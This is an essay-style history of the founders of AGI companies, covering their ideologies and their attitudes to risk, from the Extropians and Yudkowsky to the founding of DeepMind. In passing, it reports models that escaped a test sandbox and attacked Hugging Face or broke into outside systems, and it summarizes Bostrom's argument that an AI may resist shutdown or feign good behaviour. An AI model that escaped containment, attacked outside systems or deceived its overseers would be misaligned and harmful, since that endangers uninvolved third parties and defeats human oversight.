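# Founder ideology and risk tolerance in the origins of AI companies

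## Who founded the AGI companies, and what do ideology and risk tolerance mean here?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Between 2010 and 2025, a small group of well-connected and well-funded researchers and entrepreneurs started companies to build it or something close to it. Many of them had also said the technology could be catastrophic.

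Explanations of why the founders went ahead tend to start from either their beliefs or how much risk they would accept. Both are harder to determine than they seem, because founders may act on beliefs other than the ones they announce to investors, and someone who risks their own savings on a venture that will probably fail is not necessarily willing to risk a stranger's life.

### The six companies

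| Company | Founders | First funders | Stated purpose at the start | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind (2010) | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg, Mustafa Suleyman | Peter Thiel's Founders Fund, Jaan Tallinn and other private investors | To "solve intelligence" | Part of Google since 2014, now Google DeepMind |
| OpenAI (2015) | Sam Altman and Elon Musk (co-chairs), Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and seven other founding members | Donors, among them Altman, Musk, Brockman, Thiel, Reid Hoffman and Amazon Web Services | To advance AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity as a whole | Public benefit corporation (a for-profit that must weigh a stated public purpose); plans to list its shares in 2027 |
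| Anthropic (2021) | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and colleagues from OpenAI | Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and others | To build reliable, steerable, general AI systems | Listed on the stock market in November 2026 |
| xAI (2023) | Musk, with staff from other leading AI labs | Musk and private investors | To "understand the true nature of the universe" | Part of SpaceX, under the name SpaceXAI |
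| Safe Superintelligence, or SSI (2024) | Sutskever, Daniel Gross, Daniel Levy | Sequoia Capital and other venture firms | To build a safe superintelligence and nothing else | Private; no product by late August 2026 |
| Thinking Machines Lab (2025) | Mira Murati and former OpenAI colleagues | Andreessen Horowitz and others | To make AI easier to understand and customize, and more generally capable | Private; released its first model in July 2026 |

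Strictly, an AGI company is one whose stated purpose from the start was to build AGI. Thinking Machines Lab, in the last row of the table, fits this definition only loosely, because its public statement of purpose never mentions AGI. The company commits to models at the frontier of capability, but also to systems that work with people, "instead of focusing solely on making fully autonomous AI systems". It is in the table mainly because of where its founders came from.

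The AGI companies that started after OpenAI (Anthropic, xAI, SSI and Thinking Machines Lab) all had founders who came from it. The launch announcement from OpenAI (2015) lists three people who later helped to found rivals: Musk (xAI), Sutskever (SSI) and the researcher John Schulman, whom Contrary Research names among Murati's co-founders at Thinking Machines Lab. Before starting Anthropic, Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice president of research and his sister Daniela was its vice president of safety and policy. At least nine more OpenAI employees joined them, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). Sutskever started SSI some months after a failed attempt to remove Altman as OpenAI's chief executive (Hetzner, 2024). One of his two partners was an OpenAI colleague.

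The backers overlap as well. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, invested early in DeepMind and then led the $124 million round that Anthropic (2021) announced as its first. Thiel backed both DeepMind and OpenAI.

AI companies now raise far more money than they did in 2015. That year, OpenAI's donors committed $1 billion, and the founders expected to spend "only a tiny fraction of this in the next few years". In November 2026, investors wired the company $11 billion as part of a funding round that valued it at $1.25 trillion, according to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*. Musk's company took the name SpaceXAI in July 2026, five months after merging with the rocket maker SpaceX, as Moon (2026) reported in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*. SpaceX went public in June, and Anthropic followed in November with the biggest public offering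 ever, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: SpaceX + Tesla, the Mega-Merger Roadmap*.

Thinking Machines was in talks in 2026 to raise money at a valuation of at least $40 billion (The Information, *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions*), even though the company admitted that its only model at that point was not the best available (Constantin, 2026, *Thinking Machines Inkling*).

### How "AGI" became a company word

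The term "AGI" is older than any of these companies and caught on through a book title. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection on AI with broad, human-level abilities. Goertzel thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel didn't love it but found nothing better. Some years later he learned that another researcher, Mark Gubrud, had used the phrase in a 1997 article on future technology and its dangers.

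The futurist Ray Kurzweil was already using the term "strong AI", but the two editors disliked it for two reasons. It implied that existing systems were "weak", which didn't suit a chess champion like Deep Blue. Philosophers also used it for a different claim, that a machine which behaves as if it has a mind really has one. AGI avoided both problems and echoed the "g factor", the general ability that IQ tests are meant to measure. Goertzel still had doubts about the new term, because no real intelligence is completely general and nobody agrees on what intelligence is. Legg helped write a paper that collected more than 70 definitions of it.

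Legg took the idea into business when he co-founded DeepMind in 2010, and he is now Google DeepMind's chief AGI scientist, according to the encyclopedia entry *Shane Legg*. The entry defines AGI as an AI that can do practically any cognitive task a human can. OpenAI's 2015 announcement described the same idea without using the term, referring to "human-level AI" and to systems that reach human performance on "virtually every intellectual task". By 2018 OpenAI had adopted the term in its charter and defined it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A machine could meet one of these definitions but not the other. Sutskever's SSI aims instead for superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability.

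Some critics think the vagueness is useful to the companies. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that a promise with no clear definition or date is nearly impossible to check, so it can hold investors' attention far longer than ordinary hype can. This seems right about the effect of the vagueness but is less convincing about its origin, because Goertzel and Legg were already struggling with it when the term had almost no commercial value.

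### Ideology, strategy and publicity

Founder ideology here means the beliefs about technology, society and the future that founders used to justify starting and steering a company. It differs from strategy, which is a plan for reaching a goal given the rivals and money available, and from publicity, which is what a company tells outsiders to win them over. In practice the three overlap, as Musk's career shows.

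Musk was expressing a belief when he said that "with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon", which *Elon Musk once said 'with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon.'* (Pastis, 2023) reports alongside the news that he was starting an AI company. His decision to build an alternative to ChatGPT, which he had hinted at for months according to *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft* (Metz and McBride, 2023), was a strategy. His company's mission to understand the universe may also be a sincere belief, but it is very effective publicity.

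Someone who thinks AI is dangerous could campaign for a ban, fund safety research at a university, or worry and do nothing. To start an AI company instead, they need at least one more belief, usually that someone else will build the technology anyway and do it worse. Dario Amodei's version of this belief comes from the history of the atomic bomb. He used to give every new Anthropic employee a copy of *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, and has compared himself to Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction and then pressed the United States to build the weapon before Germany could. VandeHei (2026) reports these details in *How to think about the AI gods*, a digest of the journalist Kevin Roose's book *The AGI Chronicles*.

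A belief that a founder repeated in private, held before there was money in it, or made sacrifices for deserves more credit than one that appears only in announcements, which may be a sales pitch. OpenAI's 2015 text is mixed evidence. The founders sacrificed financial return, at least for the time being, but they also wrote that they hoped their goal and structure would matter most "to the best in the field", the people they wanted to hire. Altman's beliefs are harder to judge. According to VandeHei's summary of Roose, many former colleagues complain that he tells different people different things. If they are right, his public statements are weak evidence of what he believes.

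### Three kinds of risk

Risk tolerance, as economists and psychologists usually study it, is a willingness to accept a chance of loss to oneself in return for a chance of gain. Founders take this kind of risk. Brockman, formerly chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, put his next years into a nonprofit. If it had failed, he would have lost some time, the pay he could have earned elsewhere and perhaps some reputation. It didn't fail, and in 2026 he acknowledged in testimony that his share of the company's for-profit side might be worth over $20 billion, and possibly closer to $30 billion, according to Axios' *The death of AI idealism*.

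Investors risk their capital. In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia took a substantial stake in SSI, a lab with no product (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). In *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元*, the Chinese journalist 余 (2026) put the investment at $5 billion and SSI's valuation at about $32 billion. Nvidia could lose all of that money, but no more. Its real exposure is probably smaller, because SSI had relied mainly on Google's chips and will now run on Nvidia's, so some of the money may well come back as orders.

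Another kind of risk is risk to others, meaning harm from a company's technology to people who had no say in building it. A modest example occurred the same month. During an internal test, OpenAI's models found a flaw in the closed environment meant to contain them, got out and attacked Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI models, as 余 also describes. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part and stood to gain nothing from the test. The most extreme risk to others is existential risk, a chance of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

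It is tempting to reason from a founder's boldness with money to a founder's boldness with everyone else's safety. The inference is poor, and a small calculation with invented figures shows why. Take a company worth $10 billion that is about to release a product. With probability 0.9 the release adds $2 billion to the company's value. With probability 0.1 it does $100 billion of damage to other people, of which the company can pay at most the $10 billion it has. The owners' expected result is

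0.9 × $2 billion − 0.1 × $10 billion = +$0.8 billion,

while the expected result for everybody together is

0.9 × $2 billion − 0.1 × $100 billion = −$8.2 billion.

An owner who has no taste for gambling and only adds up the expected dollars goes ahead. A more timid owner might hold back, but out of fear of losing the $10 billion, not out of concern for the other $90 billion. So the choice to impose a risk can depend on who bears the loss and whether the founder cares about them, which a questionnaire about gambling with one's own money doesn't measure.

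Extinction is the one case in which the founder would share the loss, because the founder would die along with everyone else. The gains are still unequal, since few other people hold $20 billion of stock.

### How venture capital pays

Venture capital funds invest in young companies and rely on a few very large successes to make up for many failures. Suppose a fund puts $10 million into each of ten companies. Six fail and return nothing, two return $10 million each, one returns $30 million and one returns $300 million. The fund has turned $100 million into $350 million. Without the best company, it would have turned $90 million into $50 million.

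An investor who expects results like these cares more about the size of the largest possible return than the chance of getting it. A 90 percent chance of doubling the money is worth 1.8 times the stake on average. A 5 percent chance of a hundredfold return is worth 5 times the stake, so the investor should prefer it, even though it fails nineteen times in twenty. The founder has only one company and can't spread the bet, so a founder who takes those odds will probably fail. Harm to outsiders doesn't average out either, because one company's success doesn't help people injured by another.

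A machine that can do most intellectual work offers investors about as large a potential return as any pitch could. This helps to explain how SSI had raised $7 billion by August 2026 (Globes, *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*, 2026) without having released a product. Belsunces Gonçalves adds that venture investors speculate ethically as well as financially, because backing projects that claim to safeguard humanity means they can present an extreme bet as a duty.

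But the portfolio arithmetic fits the later investments better than the earliest funding. OpenAI's first backers were donors to a nonprofit and held no shares. Anthropic's first round included the Center for Emerging Risk Research, which was not a typical venture fund, and Tallinn, who led the round, invested his own money.

### What the evidence is, and who has an interest in it

Court records are the best source for what founders thought before they knew how things would turn out, because lawyers can force the release of private emails and witnesses answer under oath. But Musk was running a for-profit competitor when he sued OpenAI over its move away from its nonprofit origins, so each side had a commercial reason to describe the founding in its own favor. The scope of a lawsuit also limits which questions lawyers can ask. Axios reported that on the third day of Musk's testimony, Judge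 Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled talk of AI catastrophe and extinction outside the scope of the case. The trial record therefore likely contains more about money and control than about danger.

Biographers get closer to character, but they depend on the people who agree to talk, and they already know how events turned out. VandeHei's digest of Roose describes three chief executives as a survivalist, a seller and a scientist. These labels are memorable but perhaps a little too neat, since an author writing about personalities will tend to conclude that personality explains the companies. Memoir has the same weakness, and memoirists also want to have been right.

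Surveys of entrepreneurs cover many people, but they rely on self-reports and often miss founders whose companies failed early. There are so few AGI founders that a survey of thousands of entrepreneurs might include none of them. Theoretical work like Belsunces Gonçalves's draws on the public statements of AI leaders and treats both their promises and their warnings as contributing to hype, so it is unclear what a founder could say that would count against the theory.

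The founders have an interest in how their story is told. Axios describes how the men behind the biggest labs pitched themselves as a safer and less greedy alternative to earlier technology leaders. That pitch helps with recruits, donors and regulators, and even a warning of doom signals to investors that the product is powerful. This doesn't make the founders' accounts false, but a statement against the speaker's interest is stronger evidence than a flattering one. A good example is Brockman's admission about his $20 billion, made in a case about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose.

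## Which ideas did the founders start from?

By 2000, readers of a few email lists were arguing about most of the ideas that AI founders would later cite. Many expected machines to surpass people within decades, and they disagreed about whether to speed up that development. The founders got a separate set of ideas, about which companies are worth starting, from Silicon Valley investors.

### Transhumanism and the Extropians

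Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing. Its first organized form was Extropianism. Max More, an English philosopher who had changed his name from Max O'Connor, promoted it from California starting in the late 1980s. The Observer (1995) described the movement as having its own T-shirts, handshake and greeting ("Upward and Outward!").

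*The Extropian Principles*, in a version that circulated in 1996, included self-transformation, "dynamic optimism", the use of technology to overcome natural limits, and "spontaneous order", meaning voluntary, decentralized cooperation. Max More's later version, published in The Rational Argumentator as *Principles of Extropy*, called for removing "political, cultural, biological, and psychological limits to continuing development". Humanity+'s *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* treats his principles as the first comprehensive statement of transhumanism.

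These principles favor building things over waiting for an authority to approve, but they give a would-be founder little guidance on what to build. Someone could follow them just as well by working on gene therapy or rockets.

### The Singularity

The idea that singled out AI was the Singularity, the point at which machines become smarter than people and the future becomes unpredictable. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, told a NASA symposium in 1993 that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he wrote that "the human era will be ended" soon afterward.

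The general idea was older. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) trace it to the historian Henry Adams, who extrapolated from the growth of coal mining and predicted that progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. They find three separate mechanisms in Vinge's paper: technology keeps accelerating, smart machines design smarter ones, and people compete. Vinge thought superintelligence offered such large gains that people would do anything to get it first. Competition matters most to a founder, because if Vinge was right, one person's restraint changes very little.

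The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known attempt to turn all this into a law. He argued that although any single technology grows quickly and then levels off, its successor takes over on a steeper curve, so overall progress stays exponential. He therefore expected human and machine intelligence to merge in the mid-2040s, and he called the Singularity humanity's "destiny". Fisher and Severini note that many critics regard this as religion.

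Kurzweil's curve, whether or not it was sound, gave founders a timetable. Shane Legg has traced his forecast to reading Kurzweil in about 2001, and at the end of 2011 he still thought 2025 was the most likely year for human-level AI. For someone who expected it around then, founding a company in 2010 was early but not unreasonable.

Kurzweil used "singularitarian" for anyone who understood the Singularity and had thought about what it meant for their own life. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, reserved it for activists who intended to bring the Singularity about.

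### Yudkowsky's case for speed

Yudkowsky was 17 when he advertised his web pages to the Extropians' email list. His message, *Sites* (1996), included an "Interim Meaning Of Life": "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

A year later he thought he could prove it. He reconstructed the argument in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, one of several essays from 2008 about his own mistakes. Either life has a meaning or it doesn't. If it doesn't, then every outcome is worth zero and nothing anyone does matters. If it does, people have failed for thousands of years to work out what the meaning is, so they need a superintelligence to do it. With p as the probability that life has a meaning, the argument comes to

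expected gain from building = p × (gain if life has a meaning) + (1 − p) × 0.

The second term is zero, so only the first can affect the decision. He also assumed that any mind intelligent enough to discover what is right would feel obliged to do it, which made the gain positive. If someone objected that a superintelligence might kill everyone, he could answer that if it did, either killing everyone was right or nothing is right.

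In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) set out how to build a "seed AI", a program able to redesign itself repeatedly, by 2010 and preferably by 2005. He meant these dates as deadlines rather than forecasts, because he expected nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of molecules, to produce weapons that could wipe out humanity, and he wanted AI to arrive first. A nonprofit would pay for the early work, volunteers would write open-source code, and an industry selling AI tools to programmers would build momentum. His conditions for an easy path included "rich Singularitarians in Silicon Valley" and no interference from politicians. If governments did try to regulate AI, he thought supporters should be ready to fight or evade the rules.

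In March 1999 he also started a private mailing list for the cause. Its announcement, *LIST: Singularitarians*, limited discussion to specific efforts and immediate choices, and ruled out futuristic debate.

The young Yudkowsky thought that other people's lives were already in danger and that he was planning their rescue. But he proposed to make the decision for everyone, partly out of public view, so his plan is a clear early case of someone accepting risk on behalf of others with good intentions.

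### Why he changed his mind

Yudkowsky's first doubt concerned a donor, the entrepreneur Brian Atkins. In 2000 Atkins was paying for the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the nonprofit that Yudkowsky had just helped to found and that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to *That Tiny Note of Discord*, it occurred to Yudkowsky that Atkins "would probably prefer not to die, even if life were meaningless". This meant that the second term in the formula was no longer zero. Yudkowsky thought this was a small flaw in a sound argument and tried to fix it by designing a fallback morality for the AI. That forced him to think for the first time about what such a program would do.

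The larger break came in 2002, while he was writing a science fiction story about a mindless device that made chosen outcomes happen. *My Naturalistic Awakening* describes how he compared the device with human intelligence and natural selection. All three steer the future into a narrow range of outcomes, and he called anything that does this an optimization process. More intelligence makes such a process better at hitting its target but does not tend to improve the target. He reexamined his 1997 design and concluded that it would have exterminated humanity and converted everything in reach into generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

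Yudkowsky had already been working on how to make AI safe, a problem he called Friendly AI, but had treated it as a precaution. He now decided not to start building AI until he knew how to solve it. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he also rejected an argument he had once used himself, that anyone who pauses for safety will lose to a rival who doesn't. He suspected that AGI researchers could imagine being beaten to the discovery more vividly than they could imagine their own mistake killing six billion people. He wrote that being the most careful project in the field was no protection, because the amount of care needed doesn't depend on how careful other projects are.

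He recalled these events after his views had changed, and he admits he is unsure of their order. But the documents from 1996 and 1999 survive, and they show his original views clearly enough.

Legg answered Yudkowsky in the comments under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, two years before co-founding DeepMind. He thought that trying to solve safety before building anything was risky, because without a concrete design Yudkowsky would probably overlook important problems, and he would take so long that somebody else would finish first. Most AI researchers Legg spoke to thought that worrying about AGI safety was "nuts". If one of them was going to switch on a superintelligence anyway, Legg preferred a machine that would "only probably kill us" to one that almost certainly would. His advice was to "maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI".

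Yudkowsky replied that leaving certain basic problems unsolved would be fatal, whoever built AGI first. He and Legg agreed that AGI was coming and could kill everyone, but they disagreed about whether safety comes in degrees. If it does, a somewhat more careful developer would help, and Legg had a reason to start a company. But if any of these unsolved problems would be fatal, and nobody yet knows how to solve them, another developer would only make AGI arrive sooner.

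### Rationalists and effective altruists

Yudkowsky decided that people needed to reason better before they could see the problem. His essays became the core of LessWrong, the forum he launched in 2009, and the rationalist community grew up around it. Its members try to notice their own biases, hold beliefs in proportion to the evidence, and act on a conclusion even when it sounds strange. The community brought together many of the people who took AGI seriously when most academics did not. Its principles didn't call for starting an AI company, and Yudkowsky hoped no one would.

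Effective altruism began with the question of where a donated dollar does the most good. Its followers look for problems that are large, neglected and possible to solve, and they ask what would happen if they personally did nothing. AI risk was neglected, but the movement was not easily persuaded to take it up. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, in which he asked whether the institute had a well-argued case that its work was useful at all. He declined to recommend the institute to donors. Karnofsky later came to see AI as one of the most important problems of the century, and he led Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, as it became a leading source of money for AI safety.

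Longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority, supplied much of the reasoning for that shift. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had done the essential arithmetic in a 2003 paper, *Astronomical Waste*. Suppose humanity could flourish for a billion years. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point then saves, on average,

0.01 × 1,000,000,000 = 10,000,000 years

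of that future. It would be worth delaying progress by up to ten million years to achieve it, so a delay of a decade costs almost nothing by comparison.

This can be read as a very strong argument for patience. But it also attaches enormous value to any small reduction in risk, including one a founder hopes to achieve by putting a careful company in the lead. Longtermists can therefore accept the same calculation and reach opposite conclusions about whether to join an AI lab.

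### Bostrom's *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these ideas to readers outside the Singularity email lists. The encyclopedia entry *Eliezer Yudkowsky* records Yudkowsky's influence on the book, and its main claims are close to his. A machine can be extremely intelligent and have almost any goal. Whatever the goal, gaining resources and preventing people from switching it off will probably help the machine achieve it. It may behave well while it is weak and stop once it is strong. If the first superintelligence improves quickly enough, nobody may be able to challenge it, so the way it is built could permanently determine the future.

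In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom worried that rival projects would cut corners on safety, recommended collaboration, and proposed that superintelligence should serve all of humanity. But a founder could also easily conclude from the book that no other project matters as much and that whoever builds superintelligence first decides everything.

Fisher and Severini make a related criticism of Bostrom. He presents superintelligence as likely rather than certain, but they think his argument still includes a belief about where history is heading. They add that confidence in a transformative AGI creates pressure to be first, which would mean that warning about a race helps cause it.

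Two future founders of OpenAI publicly endorsed Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter in August 2014, adding that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In a February 2015 blog post, Sam Altman called it the best thing he had seen on the subject and described superhuman machine intelligence as probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

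### What Thiel and Altman added

The idea that the answer should be a company owes more to Peter Thiel, the PayPal co-founder and investor. Thiel argued that technology had largely stagnated since about 1970, except in computing. His firm, Founders Fund, summed up the complaint in 2011 with the line "We wanted flying cars, instead we got 140 characters". On this view, the usual danger is too little ambition, and a society that stops inventing will end up fighting over what it already has.

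*Zero to One* (2014), which Thiel wrote with Blake Masters, advises founders to look for an important truth that few people accept, because a good idea that everyone recognizes will already have attracted competitors. In 2010, the feasibility of AGI was a very good candidate for such a truth. The book also advises founders to aim for monopoly. Thiel argued that companies in fierce competition have to think about survival, whereas a monopolist is free to care about its workers, its products and its effect on the world.

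Thiel meant this as business advice, but it also fits well with the fear of an AI race. A founder might want one company far ahead for safety, believing that competition makes developers careless, or for profit, as Thiel advised. It is hard for outsiders to tell which reason motivates a founder.

Altman applied a similar outlook on a larger scale. In 2014 he became president of Y Combinator, which invests in very young companies, and pushed it beyond apps and websites toward "hard tech", ventures that depend on difficult science or engineering. It backed the nuclear companies Helion and Oklo that year, and Thiel joined as a part-time partner in 2015. Altman later wrote that a hard company can be easier to start than an easy one, because talented people want to work on something that matters. Few projects fit this theory better than AGI, but the theory is about attracting talent and doesn't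 address the harm a successful project could do to outsiders.

### How the ideas reached the founders

Money and meetings mattered as much as texts. Thiel became a major donor to Yudkowsky's institute, which began holding an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, in 2006. Legg and Demis Hassabis spoke at the 2010 summit and approached Thiel there, and he later invested in DeepMind. Jaan Tallinn read Yudkowsky's essays, sought him out and later funded a group of organizations concerned with existential risk. In a conversation with Edge, he said that physicists are over-represented in these organizations.

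This helps to explain how Yudkowsky could assist the people building AGI even though he wanted it delayed. His warnings rested on the claim that superintelligence was possible and would matter more than anything else. A reader could accept that claim, doubt that the safety problem was as hard as he believed, and decide to work on building it. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI", had helped DeepMind to get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman had reason to enjoy saying this about a fierce critic, but other people's recollections agree with at least the claim about DeepMind.

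Some ideas also came through science fiction. Vinge wrote it, and Yudkowsky's 2002 insight came out of a story. The writer founders cite most is the Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks, whose Culture novels describe a rich, peaceful civilization in which superintelligent machines called Minds run nearly everything and people do as they please. Hassabis has cited the series as a picture of how life after AGI could go well. Musk named SpaceX's landing ships after vessels in it. Dario Amodei ended his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* by discussing Banks's *The Player of Games*, in which a citizen of the Culture beats a brutal empire at its own game. Amodei took from it the hope that fairness and cooperation are winning strategies.

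Banks's Culture novels give founders a picture of a good future with AI to aim for, which the literature on AI risk mostly lacks. They offer little guidance on how to get there, because they are set thousands of years after the Minds, the Culture's superintelligent AIs, turned out to be kind.

A shared conference or donor is weaker evidence of belief than a person's own words, so it helps to keep them separate:

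| Person | On the record | Only an association |
|---|---|---|
| Legg | Debated AI safety with Yudkowsky in 2008; credits Kurzweil for his timetable | Membership of the rationalist community |
| Hassabis | Admires Banks's Culture novels | Singularitarianism: he spoke at the Summit, but about neuroscience |
| Musk | Recommended Bostrom in 2014; in 2022 called William MacAskill's longtermist book *What We Owe the Future* a close match for his philosophy | Effective altruism: he spoke at one of its conferences in 2015 |
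| Altman | Recommended Bostrom in 2015; credits Yudkowsky with interesting people in AGI | Thiel's wider politics: the two were friends and business partners |
| Dario Amodei | Was an early signatory of an effective altruist pledge to give away a tenth of income; discusses Banks in print | Karnofsky's opinions: he is Amodei's brother-in-law |

The critics Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres regard most of these movements as a single family, which they call TESCREAL. The movements certainly shared members, but they gave founders different advice, and after 2022 their members fell out in public.

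### Accelerationism and the split

Accelerationism is the view that society should develop technology, including AI, as fast as possible and with few restraints. Its older philosophical form held that the only way out of the problems of capitalism and modernity is through them (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, 2026). A Silicon Valley version, effective accelerationism or "e/acc", appeared online in 2022. Its best-known advocate is the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who posted as "Beff Jezos" and whose chip company is called Extropic.

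Supporters of e/acc argue that everything good comes from growth, that free markets organize technology best, and that intelligence and energy use should feed each other without limit. This summary comes from O'Neill and colleagues, who are critics of the movement and want economies to stop pursuing growth. They object more to its faith in markets to guide technology than to its faith in technology. Of these movements, e/acc has the simplest advice for someone deciding whether to start an AI company, which is to start one now.

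The investor Marc Andreessen made the position more respectable. Fisher and Severini report that in 2023 he dismissed people who feared AI as either "naive ideologues" or "self-interested opportunists", the second group being chief executives who would profit if regulation kept out competitors. His *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published later that year in October, argued that slowing AI would lead to deaths from disease, accidents and war that AI could have prevented. It listed existential risk among the ideas of the enemy.

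Andreessen and Bostrom both count delay as a loss, but they differ almost entirely in the chance they assign to extinction. Andreessen believes that chance is effectively zero, which makes each year of delay pure loss, but if it is even one percent, reducing it matters more than avoiding delay by Bostrom's calculation. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, so his view also serves his financial interests, much as he says of the executives he criticizes.

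Thiel's views also changed, though less than it might seem, since he had been worried about stagnation all along. He had paid for much of Yudkowsky's early work. According to Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer*, he said in a private lecture in September 2025 that the modern Antichrist would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", someone like the climate activist Greta Thunberg or Yudkowsky. The day after the lecture, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title makes no exception for Legg's more careful developer.

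### The manifestos of summer 2026

In July 2026 the argument moved to Washington. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models broke into outside systems during security tests, and a Chinese company had released Kimi K3, an open-weight model close to the best available, which anyone could download and modify. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* recounts that four chief executives and a large group of employees published rival plans within two weeks.

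On July 14 Hassabis proposed a standards body that the industry would fund and the federal government would oversee. It would test advanced models before release, and testing would be voluntary at first. On July 24 Jensen Huang of Nvidia argued for open models, saying they give more people the tools to defend themselves. Amodei replied three days later by calling for mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on the chips and copying techniques that help Chinese developers, but he did not call for a blanket ban on open models. On July 28 Mark Zuckerberg of Meta proposed giving everyone a "personal superintelligence", so that no small group of companies or governments could control the future. The same day, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs asked the federal government to create international tools for slowing development if AI began to escape human control.

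Huang and Zuckerberg, like the Extropians, fear concentrated power and trust decentralization. Amodei and the employees, like Bostrom, fear that dangerous abilities will spread faster than anyone can contain them. But each executive's philosophy also suits his business. Open models increase demand for Nvidia's chips, and restrictions on them would protect Anthropic, which sells access to closed models. The employees' petition is better evidence of sincere belief, because the signatories were asking to slow the industry that pays them.

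Altman tried to accommodate both sides. He supported investment in open AI while selling closed models, and said OpenAI researchers had helped shape the employees' letter. He wanted governments, rather than any one company, to decide when to slow down. By September he agreed with Amodei on the "need to pace the frontier", according to Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate* (2026). Public self-examination of this kind seems to be mostly American. Parekh (2026), in *The AI Existential Risk Essays, US vs China*, collected fourteen perspectives on AI risk and concluded that China was not producing the same kind of essay.

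In November the dispute shifted from how fast to develop AI to what future it should lead to. Other AI leaders attacked what Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, presents as a plan for people to step aside willingly in favor of a "utopia ruled by god in a box". That future resembles the Culture in Banks's novels, whose citizens gave up governing themselves long ago and seldom seem to mind.

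## How was DeepMind founded, and why did its plans for independent oversight fail?

DeepMind was the first of the AGI companies. Its founders wanted outsiders to oversee what they built, made this a condition of selling the company to Google, and spent years asking Google for more independence than it would give. The fullest account is *The Infinity Machine* (2026) by Sebastian Mallaby, a financial writer who interviewed cofounder Demis Hassabis at length. Hassabis is the book's main subject and main source, so it helps that reporters with other sources have covered many of the same events.

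### Three founders

Shane Legg and Hassabis were both researchers at University College London when Legg gave a lecture in 2009 on the dangers of superintelligence. According to Mallaby, the lecture brought them together. Unlike most of the AI researchers Legg knew, Hassabis took the subject seriously, and he had been preparing for years to build AGI.

As a teenager, Hassabis wrote most of the code for a hit computer game, *Theme Park*. His boss offered him more than a million dollars in today's money to stay instead of going to Cambridge, but he refused, as Mallaby recounted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*. He later started a game studio, Elixir, which in Mallaby's view failed because he demanded more than his engineers could deliver. After closing it in 2005, he took a doctorate in neuroscience to learn how the brain does what he wanted a machine to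 do. He was clearly willing to give up money and risk failure himself, but that doesn't mean he was willing to risk harm to others.

Mallaby writes that Hassabis was never part of the Singularity crowd but shared its assumption that AI would be safest if a single project were far ahead. Hassabis imagined elite scientists working in seclusion, something between the Manhattan Project and the space station in the science fiction novel *Ender's Game*. He liked to point out that DeepMind's first office was near the street crossing where Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. If there were only one serious project, AI safety would depend largely on who controlled it.

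Mustafa Suleyman, whom Hassabis had known since his school days, was not an AI researcher. He had dropped out of Oxford and helped set up a telephone helpline for young Muslims. The blogger millicosm writes in *Book Review* that while Legg talked about radical life extension and Hassabis dreamed of predicting protein shapes, Suleyman talked to nurses and found that they needed better pagers. Suleyman was also the founder most eager to press Google for an ethics and safety board.

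DeepMind's three founders thought that understanding the risks put them in a unique position to protect the world, according to *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023). Suleyman told the reporters he saw no contradiction in building a technology he worried about, because the goal was "to mitigate the downsides", not to stop the technology.

### Thiel's money

London had almost no investors for a company like this. Legg knew the people around the Singularity Summit, where he and Hassabis spoke in August 2010. Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation, according to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, and gave the lecture mainly to get a minute with Peter Thiel, who funded the conference. Yudkowsky introduced them. Hassabis knew that Thiel played chess, so he talked about the balance between the bishop and the knight and saved his pitch for a second meeting at Thiel's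 house.

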